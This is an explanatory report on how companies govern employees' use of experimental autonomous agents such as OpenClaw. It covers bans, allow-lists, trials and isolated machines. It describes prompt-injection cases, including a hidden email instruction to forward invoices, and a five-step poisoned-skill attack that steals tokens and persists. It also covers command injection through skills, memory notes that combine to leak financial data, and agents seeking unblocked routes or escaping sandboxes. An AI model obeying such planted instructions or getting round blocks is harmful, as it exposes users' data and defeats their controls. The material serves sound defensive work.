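# How companies govern staff use of experimental autonomous AI agents

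## What experimental agents are and what access they get

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out on a computer or in an online account. Since early 2026, employees and executives at technology firms have been running agents that read mail and files, run commands and use accounts their users have already logged in to. Often nobody at the company had examined the software first. Many firms had to decide how to govern this use because of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack.

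An agent is experimental until the company has vetted it for ordinary work, whether an outside developer or the company's own engineers built it. An agent is unapproved if staff use it for work without the company's permission; the press calls unapproved use of AI in general "shadow AI". An agent can be either one without being the other, since a company can approve a trial of an experimental agent, and an employee can use a mature commercial agent without asking anyone.

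### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding agents on company laptops, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act rather than just answer. It defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine, and runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. The software must also have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets this definition, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

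The model itself never touches the computer. It produces text, and some of that text is a request, in a fixed format, to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The program around the model runs the tool and hands the result back as more text. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents this cycle for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Applied to an employee's request to sort the morning's work mail and draft replies to anything urgent, the cycle might go like this:

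1. The program sends the model the employee's request, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any earlier conversation.
2. The model responds with a tool request: list the unread messages. The program fetches the list through the employee's mail account and returns senders and subject lines.
3. Eleven of the subject lines are too vague to classify, so the model requests the full text of those messages. The program opens them and adds their contents to what the model has already read.
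4. The model requests changes: move the newsletters to a folder, flag a customer's complaint, save a draft reply. The complaint mentions a contract, so the model may also request a search of the employee's files, a step that the employee never spelled out.
5. The model produces text with no tool request in it. The loop ends, and the employee sees that text as the agent's report.

A short job takes one or two rounds, and a large one can take dozens. By default, Anthropic's software does not limit the number of rounds or the money spent, so unless the developer sets a limit, the run continues until the model stops calling tools.

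A company can intervene after the model requests an action and before the program carries it out. The program can refuse certain tools outright or use an approval prompt, which holds a request until a person allows it. The model receives a refusal as another result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the company has blocked one way to reach a file but left another open, the agent may find the open one.

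OpenClaw runs the same kind of loop, and its *Agent loop* lists an additional final stage, persistence, in which the software saves its state. Unlike a chatbot, OpenClaw can also start work without a prompt. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described it as a program that takes the initiative based on what it has stored about its user's life and wishes. An inbox sorter of this kind can work overnight with nobody at the keyboard.

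### Why an agent inherits its user's access

The program needs a credential to fetch the mail in step 2. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or system. A work laptop in daily use holds many of them. The browser has logged-in sessions, developers keep keys in configuration files, and the mail client has its own token.

An agent usually gets all of this without anyone deciding that it should. When a person starts a program, the operating system largely treats the program's actions as that person's. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an OpenClaw agent inherits by default the privileges of the user account that installed it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent, the agent can open any file the user can, including the keys and session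 data that OpenClaw stores. An agent used only to manage one mailbox can therefore also access source code and salary spreadsheets if its user can.

This violates the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The inbox sorter, for example, might be allowed to read and label messages in one mailbox but not to send messages or see other files. But then the agent could not look up the contract in step 4, and much of the appeal of these programs is that they can work across accounts. OpenClaw's developers give the example of a user whose brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The agent finds the receipt in the user's email and texts back the answer. Each additional account requires another credential. According to *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's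 Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees this as the basic tension in such systems, since more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

IMDA advises running several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. It concedes that this is hard to do well because standard ways of giving agents fine-grained, role-based access are still in development.

Data also leaves the company during normal use. OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, so it would send the eleven messages in step 3 to the model's provider as context. IMDA warns that users may not realise this.

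Those messages also pose a risk because other people wrote them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent reads and obeys them. For example, an email might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives both the employee's request and the hidden instruction as text, and no one has found a reliable way to make it follow only the employee's request. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" on the OpenClaw blog in January 2026.

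OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises users to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance, first by deciding who may talk to the agent and then where it may act. The maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an access rule or a sandbox. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Everyone who can message the agent can use its powers, and in a busy Slack channel that can be many people. For a single trusted user, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the machine without an approval prompt, which the maintainers call a deliberate choice.

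Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft. As Krebs on Security summarised it, an agent is vulnerable if it can see private data, reads material that outsiders may have written and can send information out. An inbox agent that can send mail meets all three conditions. Removing every outward channel would stop the theft, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent delete or misfile messages.

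Strangers can supply an agent with code as well as text. A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as querying a database. OpenClaw users can download skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) equates installing a skill with installing privileged code. Users click on an ordinary plug-in to run it, but as Goldman noted, the agent decides when to use a skill and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in permissions can spread.

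Microsoft's researchers divide what a company has to protect into identity (the tokens the agent uses), execution (the tools it can run) and persistence (the ways it can keep changes from one run to the next). Persistence is the easiest to overlook. OpenClaw, for example, keeps a long-term memory of its user's preferences and past work, and an injected instruction that gets into that memory can survive a restart. The researchers recommend running the agent where it cannot reach the company's ordinary machines, accounts and data.

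### OpenClaw from weekend project to foundation

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the software on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay. It soon became Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, but Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. By then, he wrote, his weekend project had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users star projects they like or want to follow, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. On 2 March it had 247,000 stars.

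Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in the same week as the first renaming. Within days it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to Krebs on Security. By mid-February, AI.com had run a Super Bowl ad based on its promise of an easy version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) thought the product looked like vaporware, but found it remarkable that an open-source project had reached that level of hype so fast. None of these figures measures use at work, because stars and visitors show curiosity and one person can register many agents.

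On 15 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). In a statement quoted in the blog post *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger said his goal was "an agent that even my mum can use" and that this would take much more thought about safety.

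Companies had little time to prepare. In Goldman's article of 12 February, Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran expected large firms to adopt such an uncontrollable system much more slowly than hobbyists. Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists were going first, because everyone else could learn from them. A week later, Microsoft's researchers reported that such agents were "showing up fast in enterprise pilots" and judged OpenClaw unfit for a standard work computer.

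By July 2026 the foundation was a registered American nonprofit with full-time staff. It is formally independent but closely tied to OpenAI, which is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new "claws" every week without explaining whether that meant installations, agents or people. By then Nvidia had released a version with a more secure runtime. Microsoft, despite its warnings in February, had announced Scout, a workplace agent that uses OpenClaw's technology and has its own identity.

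Version 2.0, the work of 933 contributors, followed on 30 August. To get newcomers started faster, the OpenClaw team made the installer begin with whatever is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service). This is convenient, but it also means that setup starts with the agent inheriting existing access. The trade site Techzine wondered whether the release would make OpenClaw relevant again, which suggests that the winter's excitement had faded. Development continued, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups and better ways to find installed skills. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), a listing for an anniversary interview with the project's chief architect, Vincent Koc, described him in a headline as "wooing the enterprise".

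### Other agents on work computers

OpenClaw is the best-known experimental agent, but staff use several other kinds. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot run on developers' laptops with the developers' privileges. Desktop agents such as the Cowork mode of Anthropic's Claude app do general office work, and Canale and Soulis say they are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. Some agents run in a provider's cloud and leave no trace on the laptop. Companies also build their own agents. By May 2026, Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw.

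Agents of all these kinds increasingly change things as well as look up information. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that alter something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

### Policy, control and norm

A policy is a written rule, such as a company's ban on OpenClaw on its laptops. A control is a technical or procedural barrier that enforces the rule, such as management software that blocks the installer. A norm is what staff do and expect of each other. If there were a norm against using the agent, colleagues would object if it started answering in the team's chat channel.

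A company can have a ban, a blocked installer or colleagues who object without having the other two. If it bans an agent but doesn't block the installer, the ban depends on staff knowing about it and caring. Blocking the installer stops OpenClaw but not a home-made script, which, as Canale and Soulis point out, has no installer. Colleagues who all run the agent themselves are unlikely to object, even if the handbook bans it.

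A company that does let an agent in has more to settle than a yes or no. Microsoft's researchers describe running OpenClaw as a decision about which machine, identities and data the company is prepared to expose. In practice the company has to decide:

- whether the agent may run at all, and for which tasks;
- where it runs, on the employee's laptop or somewhere isolated;
- under whose identity it acts, the employee's or a separate one with fewer rights;
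- whose approval it needs, and for which actions;
- who watches it while it runs, and who can stop it.

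## Company rules on whether staff may run an agent

A company's first decision about an experimental agent is whether staff may run it. Many firms made that decision about OpenClaw within days in late January and February 2026, some in a single chat message. That February, WIRED described five firms' differing responses. The founder of Massive warned staff before any of them had installed the tool. Valere banned it, then gave a research team 60 days to study it. A Meta executive threatened one team with dismissal. An unnamed software company relied on its list of about 15 permitted programs, and Dubrink bought a separate computer for experiments.

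Apart from simple warnings, most such rules are versions of the four below, and companies often combine them.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost | How the company enforces it | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named agent | Installation on company machines | Staff lose the tool, and the company learns little about it | A notice to staff, plus blocks on downloads and traffic | Home computers, rented servers, renamed copies |
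| Allow-list | Any program that nobody has approved, whatever its name | A wait for every new tool | Software that manages the company's devices | Scripts that run inside an approved program |
| Time-limited trial | Use outside a small test group | Researchers' time, and a wait for everyone else | A named team, a set machine and an end date | Test agents that nobody shuts down |
| Dedicated machine | Contact with company data | The agent can do little real work | No company accounts on the machine | Someone logs in to a work account anyway |

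### Warnings and managers' orders

Jason Grad is the founder of Massive, which helps companies gather public data from the web. On the day he first saw OpenClaw, he told everyone in the company not to install it on any work machine, "because I knew there would be so much temptation," he said in *When Will Openclaw go Mainstream?* (2026), an episode of the podcast This Week in Startups. According to WIRED, his message also covered accounts linked to work.

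A message like this costs almost nothing and takes effect as soon as people read it. This one also came before anyone relied on an agent, so nobody had to give one up. But it sets a policy without any control to enforce it.

Some companies warn staff about an agent without forbidding its use. Microsoft's AI safety staff sent all employees a security review of OpenClaw, according to DigitalToday, a Korean news site that relayed a report by The Information. The reviewers wrote that OpenClaw was not a "solved version of computer use", meaning that an agent still could not operate a computer stably and safely. They urged caution with internal data, but DigitalToday did not report any ban or other restriction.

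The Meta executive, speaking anonymously, told WIRED about a much blunter order to the team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. This threat will probably deter more people than a memo would, but it also gives anyone who has already installed the agent a good reason to keep quiet. That is a problem if the agent has exposed a password that the company needs to replace.

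The order applied to one executive's team, but later reports described it as a ban across all of Meta. Attack of the Fanboy based an article on WIRED's report and headlined it *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, lists Meta among the companies that banned the tool. The security vendor Adversa AI wrote that Meta, Google and Naver had all banned it from their corporate networks.

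WIRED's account describes an order from one Meta manager and doesn't establish a company-wide ban. Another Meta manager could have given a different order or none. A company-wide policy usually comes with security staff who enforce it and a way to request exceptions, while a manager's order may lapse when the manager moves on. Counting company bans from headlines will therefore give too high a number.

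### Company-wide bans

The clearest company-wide bans came from three South Korean companies: Naver, which runs the country's biggest search engine; Kakao, which runs its main messaging app; and Danggeun, which runs a neighbourhood marketplace. In early February, all three told employees, including developers, that they could not freely use OpenClaw at work, according to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026). A Kakao representative said the company's notice restricted the agent "on our internal network and work devices." Danggeun blocked access to both OpenClaw and Moltbook, the social network for agents, according to Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*. Korean firms had not singled out an AI tool in this way since early 2025, when many restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

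DeepSeek had raised fears about where users' data went. Bizhankook attributed the companies' decision on OpenClaw to a further worry that their existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems. The network equipment maker Cisco had warned that such an agent could open covert data channels that ordinary leak-prevention software would struggle to detect.

Gartner, a research firm that advises many large companies on technology, gave similar advice. It called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). One reason was that OpenClaw stored credentials in plain text, so anyone who broke into the machine could read them. CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026) lists the four steps that Gartner recommended:

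- block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately, both to prevent secret installs and to identify people who try to get around the block;
- replace any company credentials that OpenClaw has accessed, so that stolen copies stop working;
- allow OpenClaw only in isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) that are separate from live systems, and give it throwaway credentials;
- prohibit skills that nobody has vetted.

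Companies can still test the agent under the third step of Gartner's advice, so it is not a total ban. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told CSO Online that companies should prohibit OpenClaw altogether because "There is no security model." He also said he was looking forward to trying it himself over the weekend.

To enforce a ban, a company can set its laptops to block the installer and its network to block connections to the download site. Both measures depend on recognising the software, but OpenClaw's name kept changing. When Willison checked the project's history in May, he found that it had also briefly been called Clawdis, bringing the total to five names in a little over two months. A filter for "clawdbot" will miss "openclaw". The code is also open source, so anyone can publish a copy under another name.

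Written rules can be broader than filters. Kakao's notice included the agent's former names. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* forbade staff to use or install OpenClaw, Moltbook, Moltbot, Clawdbot "or any related/associated tools" on any company device or server. The broad wording closes a loophole, but staff have to guess which tools count as related, such as whether the ban covers Scout, the Microsoft agent that uses OpenClaw's technology. The notice also treats Moltbook as another name for the agent, a sign of how quickly companies had to write these rules.

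Employees can also get around a block on their work laptops by running the agent somewhere the company does not manage. An employee might install it on a home computer and log in to work mail from there. CSO Online's article warns that such an agent can still reach company applications through the browser or a skill.

The employee doesn't need a spare computer to run an agent. Security Boulevard reported that by February, Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud all offered to install OpenClaw on a rented server with one click. So a company has to control accounts as well as devices, for example by requiring an administrator's consent before outside software can connect to a work mailbox.

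### The allow-list

A ban blocks only the software it names, so the security team has to write a new rule for each new agent. An allow-list avoids this by blocking every program that isn't on it. At the unnamed company in WIRED's report, an executive said that corporate devices could run only about 15 programs and that the system should automatically block anything else. That rule would cover OpenClaw under any name, as well as agents released later.

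The drawback is that staff have to ask for every new tool, and someone has to examine it. A list of 15 programs may suit a sales department, but developers, who constantly try small tools and write their own, would find it much harder to work with.

Developers are also the staff who can most easily get around an allow-list. OpenClaw and many home-made agents are scripts that another program, such as Node.js or Python, runs. If that program is on the list, a simple check of which program is starting will let the agent run. A stricter system also checks the scripts, but then the company has to approve them one by one, including those its own developers have just written.

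An update can also add an agent to a program the company has already approved. Anthropic added Cowork to its Claude app, and Google put an agent into the Chrome browser. A company that approved Chrome for reading web pages might find that the browser can now act on those pages in the user's logged-in accounts. So an allow-list has to specify which features staff may use, and someone has to review it when the software changes. The executive spoke anonymously, and WIRED's account gives no figures on how often the company's list had failed.

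### Trials and dedicated machines

Valere, which builds software for other organisations, went from banning OpenClaw to testing it in about a week. WIRED reported that when an employee suggested the agent in an internal channel for new technology, the company's president replied that its use was strictly banned. The chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could get into the company's cloud services and from there into clients' data. He then let the research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and ways to fix them.

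The team initially advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. The researchers added that users would have to accept that someone could trick the agent. These precautions are sensible and close to what OpenClaw's own maintainers recommend, but they don't settle whether a firm with clients' data should use the agent. Pistone gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make it secure enough, and said the company would otherwise drop it. The deadline fell after WIRED published its report, and Valere's final decision is not publicly known.

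A trial lets a company learn things it would not learn from a ban, and an end date forces it to decide. But the test conditions limit what it learns, since an agent that behaves well on an old computer with no client data may still be dangerous on a developer's laptop. In the CSO Online article, Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, proposed a trial closer to ordinary work. Interested staff would run OpenClaw on machines that the company manages but has cut off from internal systems, and the security team would watch the agents' activity and outgoing traffic for anything unusual. This would show more about everyday use, but the company would have to monitor the agents throughout.

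Etay Maor, a threat researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, told VentureBeat that organisations try an AI tool, lose interest and leave agents running with working credentials. He called these "ghost agents" and said that companies should manage agents the way a personnel department manages staff, from their first day to their removal. For a trial like Valere's, that would mean listing all the agent's accounts at the start and cancelling them at the end.

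The chief technology officer of Dubrink, a compliance software company in Prague, bought a machine with no connection to company systems or accounts, and employees could experiment with OpenClaw on it. *OpenClaw*, from the business magazine Chief Executive, similarly advises boards to confine experiments to separate hardware and keep agents away from live data. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* also treats the agent as a research project for a disposable test environment.

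An agent that goes wrong on such a machine can damage only the machine and whatever people have put on it. The machine costs little, but Korean buyers might have had to wait for one in February. Asiae.co.kr's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reported that the Mac mini, a popular computer for running OpenClaw, was out of stock at Korea's big online shops and that Apple quoted more than a month for delivery.

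The larger drawback is that isolation makes the agent less useful. An agent without access to staff email can't sort it, and Dubrink's technology chief told WIRED that the company was not using OpenClaw to solve business problems. Staff may be tempted to connect just one work account to see what the agent can do. Once someone does, the separate machine no longer keeps the agent away from company data, so later technical measures focus on the agent's accounts as much as its hardware.

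### Whether bans push use out of sight

The main objection to bans is that people who want a tool will secretly use it anyway. Adversa AI makes this argument by comparing OpenClaw with ChatGPT. Some firms banned ChatGPT, but staff kept trying to use it directly or through other services, and three years later most organisations had adopted something similar. On this view, a ban leaves a company with the same risk but less knowledge of it, and an employee who runs a forbidden agent at home will not ask the security team how to set it up safely.

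Adversa AI sells AI security, so it benefits commercially when companies choose a security strategy over a ban. But people who issued bans share part of its view. Grad said on the podcast that users had for decades "thrown away their security" whenever something solved a problem for them. Unlike Adversa, he favored a ban, and he told staff to keep OpenClaw off their machines before they could become attached to it.

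A company that bans agents gives up, at least for a while, whatever early users gain from them. Another guest on the same episode, Ryan Yannelli, who runs the psychiatric documentation software company NextVisit, was already using OpenClaw for weekly recaps, customer retention and issue tracking. In Korea, Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the AI company Upstage, wrote that people should be cautious but "test and build as much as we can."

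Supporters of a ban can reply that it need not be permanent, and that the first weeks were an especially bad time to allow OpenClaw. CSO Online cites a researcher who found more than 42,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the internet. Of those he verified, 93% had a critical flaw that let outsiders bypass the login. Many owners had abandoned their copies, which still ran outdated code. The security firm Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, according to Security Boulevard. A company that waited two months avoided some of these dangers, even if it later allowed OpenClaw.

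Massive and Valere both used the time this way. Grad told WIRED that his approach was to limit possible harm first and investigate afterwards. Within weeks of telling its staff to stay away from OpenClaw, Massive had tested it on isolated cloud machines and released ClawPod, an add-on that lets OpenClaw agents reach the web through Massive's service. The company still did not allow unprotected use on its own systems.

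Gartner's first step also partly answers the objection, because a block can show who wants the tool. If 40 people in one department try to download OpenClaw, the security team knows whom to talk to and perhaps whom to invite to a trial. This only works on the company's machines and network, so someone who goes straight to a personal laptop never triggers the block.

The disagreement is largely about what staff do after a ban, and public information about these firms doesn't resolve it. None of these accounts includes a count of agents before and after a ban, and surveys of hidden use rarely separate firms with bans from firms without them. The cases do show that a ban is weakest when the firm does nothing further, because staff then have no approved way to try the tool and no reason to expect one. A firm like Valere could at least tell staff when to expect an answer.

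### The rules by late 2026

The advice soon became less absolute. In May, Gartner recorded *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar on the security risks of AI agents and OpenClaw. In the description, Gartner mentions increasingly urgent demand from employees and promises to explain how to use OpenClaw safely. By June, Assured (2026), a British cybersecurity publication, was advising security chiefs to find out where staff already used the agent and then decide whether to approve it, add safeguards or refuse it. Both assume that staff already use OpenClaw or soon will.

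Kakao changed its position towards customers by connecting OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for linking AI tools to services such as its calendar and maps, according to DigitalToday's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw*. Users have to consent to sharing their data, and the connection token expires after ten minutes. This doesn't mean that Kakao's employees may now run the agent at work. A company can reasonably offer customers a connection to their own data while keeping the agent away from its source code.

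Companies also began to restrict well-established products for reasons that had little to do with vetting. In June, Microsoft temporarily barred employees from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it feared that Anthropic's new data retention rules could leave sensitive information exposed in Anthropic's systems, according to *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026). *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) described reports in July that Alibaba had barred staff from using Anthropic's tools at work, including the coding agent Claude Code. By October, Meta and Microsoft both wanted employees to stop using Claude so that the companies would rely less on outside AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026).

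These restrictions are partly commercial, and they need to be enforced differently. A company that pays for its staff's access to a model can switch that access off centrally, without searching laptops, but it is harder to stop employees who have personal subscriptions.

Personal agents in general raise the same difficulty. ClawBeat, summarising an October article in The Hacker News, reports that employees connect their own assistants to company systems by clicking a consent screen for a cloud service, saving a work password in a browser that the agent controls, or pasting in an access key. None of these requires installing anything on a work laptop, so a rule that covers only company devices and the office network, like Kakao's in February, would miss an agent that reaches a cloud account from elsewhere.

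## Separate machines, accounts and credentials for agents

Even in a trial, an attacker may trick an agent or the agent may make a mistake, and the harm then depends on what the agent can access. Microsoft's security researchers centered their February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw around this point. They told companies to treat the agent as untrusted code with lasting credentials, assume it will eventually process malicious input, and plan for containment and recovery instead of relying on prevention alone.

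### How a poisoned skill gains lasting control

The researchers illustrated the danger with a malicious skill. The scenario is a plausible attack rather than a record of a real one, and the company has a chance to interrupt it at each step:

1. Distribution: an attacker publishes the skill on ClawHub, perhaps disguised as a utility, and promotes it in community channels. The company can't prevent this, but it can restrict its agents to skills from sources and publishers it has approved.
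2. Installation: a developer or the agent itself installs the skill because it seems to suit a task. In a permissive setup, this happens without anyone's approval. The company can require a person to approve each installation, as for any outside code, and can pin approved skills to a reviewed version so that an update can't bring in new code.
3. Access to stored tokens: the skill searches the agent's files for tokens, settings and transcripts, and for places to leave instructions that will affect later runs. It finds little if the agent has its own machine and the company keeps the credentials elsewhere.
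4. Reuse through legitimate interfaces: the attacker uses the tokens to act through the same interfaces as any other program. The mail or cloud service receives a valid credential, so the activity looks like normal automation. An account with few rights limits what the attacker can do, and a short-lived token limits how long it works.
5. Persistence: the attacker makes changes that outlast the skill, such as a scheduled task, a permanently approved tool or a new consent that lets outside software into an account. Deleting the skill doesn't undo any of these. The company has to withdraw the consents, check the agent's saved instructions and rebuild the machine.

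An attacker can also target agents without using a skill, by posting hidden instructions on a shared feed such as Moltbook. If agents read the feed regularly, a single post can reach many of them at once. Limits on the agents' accounts, credentials and outgoing traffic help against this kind of attack, but rules about installing skills don't.

### How common malicious skills and software flaws are

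Singapore's IMDA reported in a case study of 14 May 2026 that Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub registry on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. The first audit covered 2,857 skills, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, but credits that scan to Bitdefender. On these figures, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from about 12% to about 8% as the registry grew. *ASTELD* also cites a later total of 1,184 malicious skills.

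A few accounts published many of the malicious skills. *ASTELD* attributes 354 of them to one person or group. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 569 of them to two accounts. In 607 cases, the skill offered a harmless-looking task but told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. An approved list of publishers would probably have kept most of these malicious skills out.

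There is no reliable current total of malicious skills. In late June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, was still reporting new discoveries, including two programs that steal data from Macs. By then ClawHub had 65,175 listings, according to Xiong and Zhang (2026) in *After the Party*. They tested the registry's three automated scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. After having people review a sample from a pool of 276 skills, they estimated that the weakest scanner caught about 22% of the skills in that pool that deserved a closer look, and the best about 61%. The scanners also raise false alarms. In one month this spring, the team handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly flagged, according to the OpenClaw blog.

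A skill can give an attacker a way in even when its author is honest. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills in a March copy of ClawHub for accidental flaws and confirmed 315 in which input from the agent could end up running as code. For example, a travel skill might give the agent a command with a blank for a city's name. An attacker could put their own command where a web page should name the city, and the agent would copy it into the blank.

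Li and colleagues tried this kind of attack with a live agent on 200 skills that their tools had flagged. The agent ran the planted command in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own command line before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases. Reviewing skills would therefore have prevented few of these attacks, so companies still have to limit what the agent's command line can reach.

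OpenClaw itself also has flaws. IMDA cited over 400 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) as of late April. Over 100 were rated "high" severity and over 10 were critical, meaning that a remote attacker might easily take full control without logging in. Public databases have since added hundreds more, though their totals differ widely.

Steinberger objects that raw counts of security reports are misleading. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. He has a stake in the software's reputation, and his own team decides which reports are valid, but even his figures include hundreds of real flaws in less than four months.

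The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the code under an OpenAI initiative. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own account. The August release included the fixes. A cumulative count of vulnerabilities includes flaws that the developers fixed long ago, so it is a poor measure of the risk of running the latest version, but it does show why IMDA tells companies to install updates promptly.

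### A disposable machine

Microsoft's minimum requirement is a virtual machine or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work. A company should treat this machine as disposable. A clean machine has no browser sessions, developer keys or salary files for a malicious skill to find. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a setup scan that, on a clean machine, will find only the AI accounts and keys the company has put there.

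Many developers would run an agent in a container rather than a virtual machine, because a container starts faster and uses less memory. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel can break out of the container and reach everything else on the host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the layer that separates the virtual machine from the host.

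IMDA warns against relying on containers or virtual machines alone. The shared kernel is a problem only for containers, but neither protects the credentials inside it. If an employee gives the agent the token for a work mailbox, an attacker can read the mail without escaping the container or virtual machine. IMDA recommends also restricting outgoing traffic, limiting the agent's identity and logging its actions.

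*Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation for agents that Microsoft was offering or planning in Windows by June. The lightest confines one process to certain files and network addresses, and Microsoft recommends it for coding agents that must respond quickly. A stronger option runs the agent in a separate Windows session under its own user account, away from the employee's desktop and clipboard. For riskier work, Microsoft planned very small virtual machines, citing research in which language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes. A company can also run the agent on a rented computer in Microsoft's cloud.

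Ready-made isolation can have flaws too. In August, *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reported a network configuration mistake in NemoClaw, Nvidia's more secure version of OpenClaw. A malicious website could use the mistake to reach a model running on the same computer and plant lasting instructions in the agent.

Once someone turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, its containers by default have no network access and can't change their own system files. Without the sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run on the same machine as the Gateway, the part of OpenClaw that holds the credentials and enforces the rules. One built-in command shows where the agent's commands will run, and another checks for unsafe settings. IMDA suggests testing the restrictions more directly by asking the agent to do something it should be unable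 to do, such as open a forbidden file.

A disposable machine is also easy to rebuild, and both Microsoft and IMDA recommend that companies do so routinely. Microsoft recommends reinstalling regularly, and immediately after any strange behaviour. IMDA adds that a restart is not enough and that the company should restore the machine from a clean image. If the agent used online storage or other outside services, the company may have to restore those as well.

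OpenClaw keeps its working files in one folder, and a backup of that folder contains no credentials. A backup of the whole installation is simpler to restore, but it includes credentials that an attacker may already have stolen. Either backup might also contain malicious instructions.

Harmful notes in an agent's memory can be hard to recognise. In IMDA's example, the memory holds one note to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note seems reasonable, but together they lead the agent to send the company's financial data to a stranger the next time someone asks for a report.

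### Separate accounts and short-lived tokens

Microsoft and IMDA both tell companies to create accounts, tokens and data only for the agent. With its own account, the agent can have fewer rights than any employee, and the log shows whether the agent or a person took an action. If the agent goes wrong, the company can close its account without locking anyone else out.

Microsoft wants agents under evaluation to see only non-sensitive data, so that even the theft of all of it would do little harm. This restriction suits a test with invented customers better than one with a real inbox.

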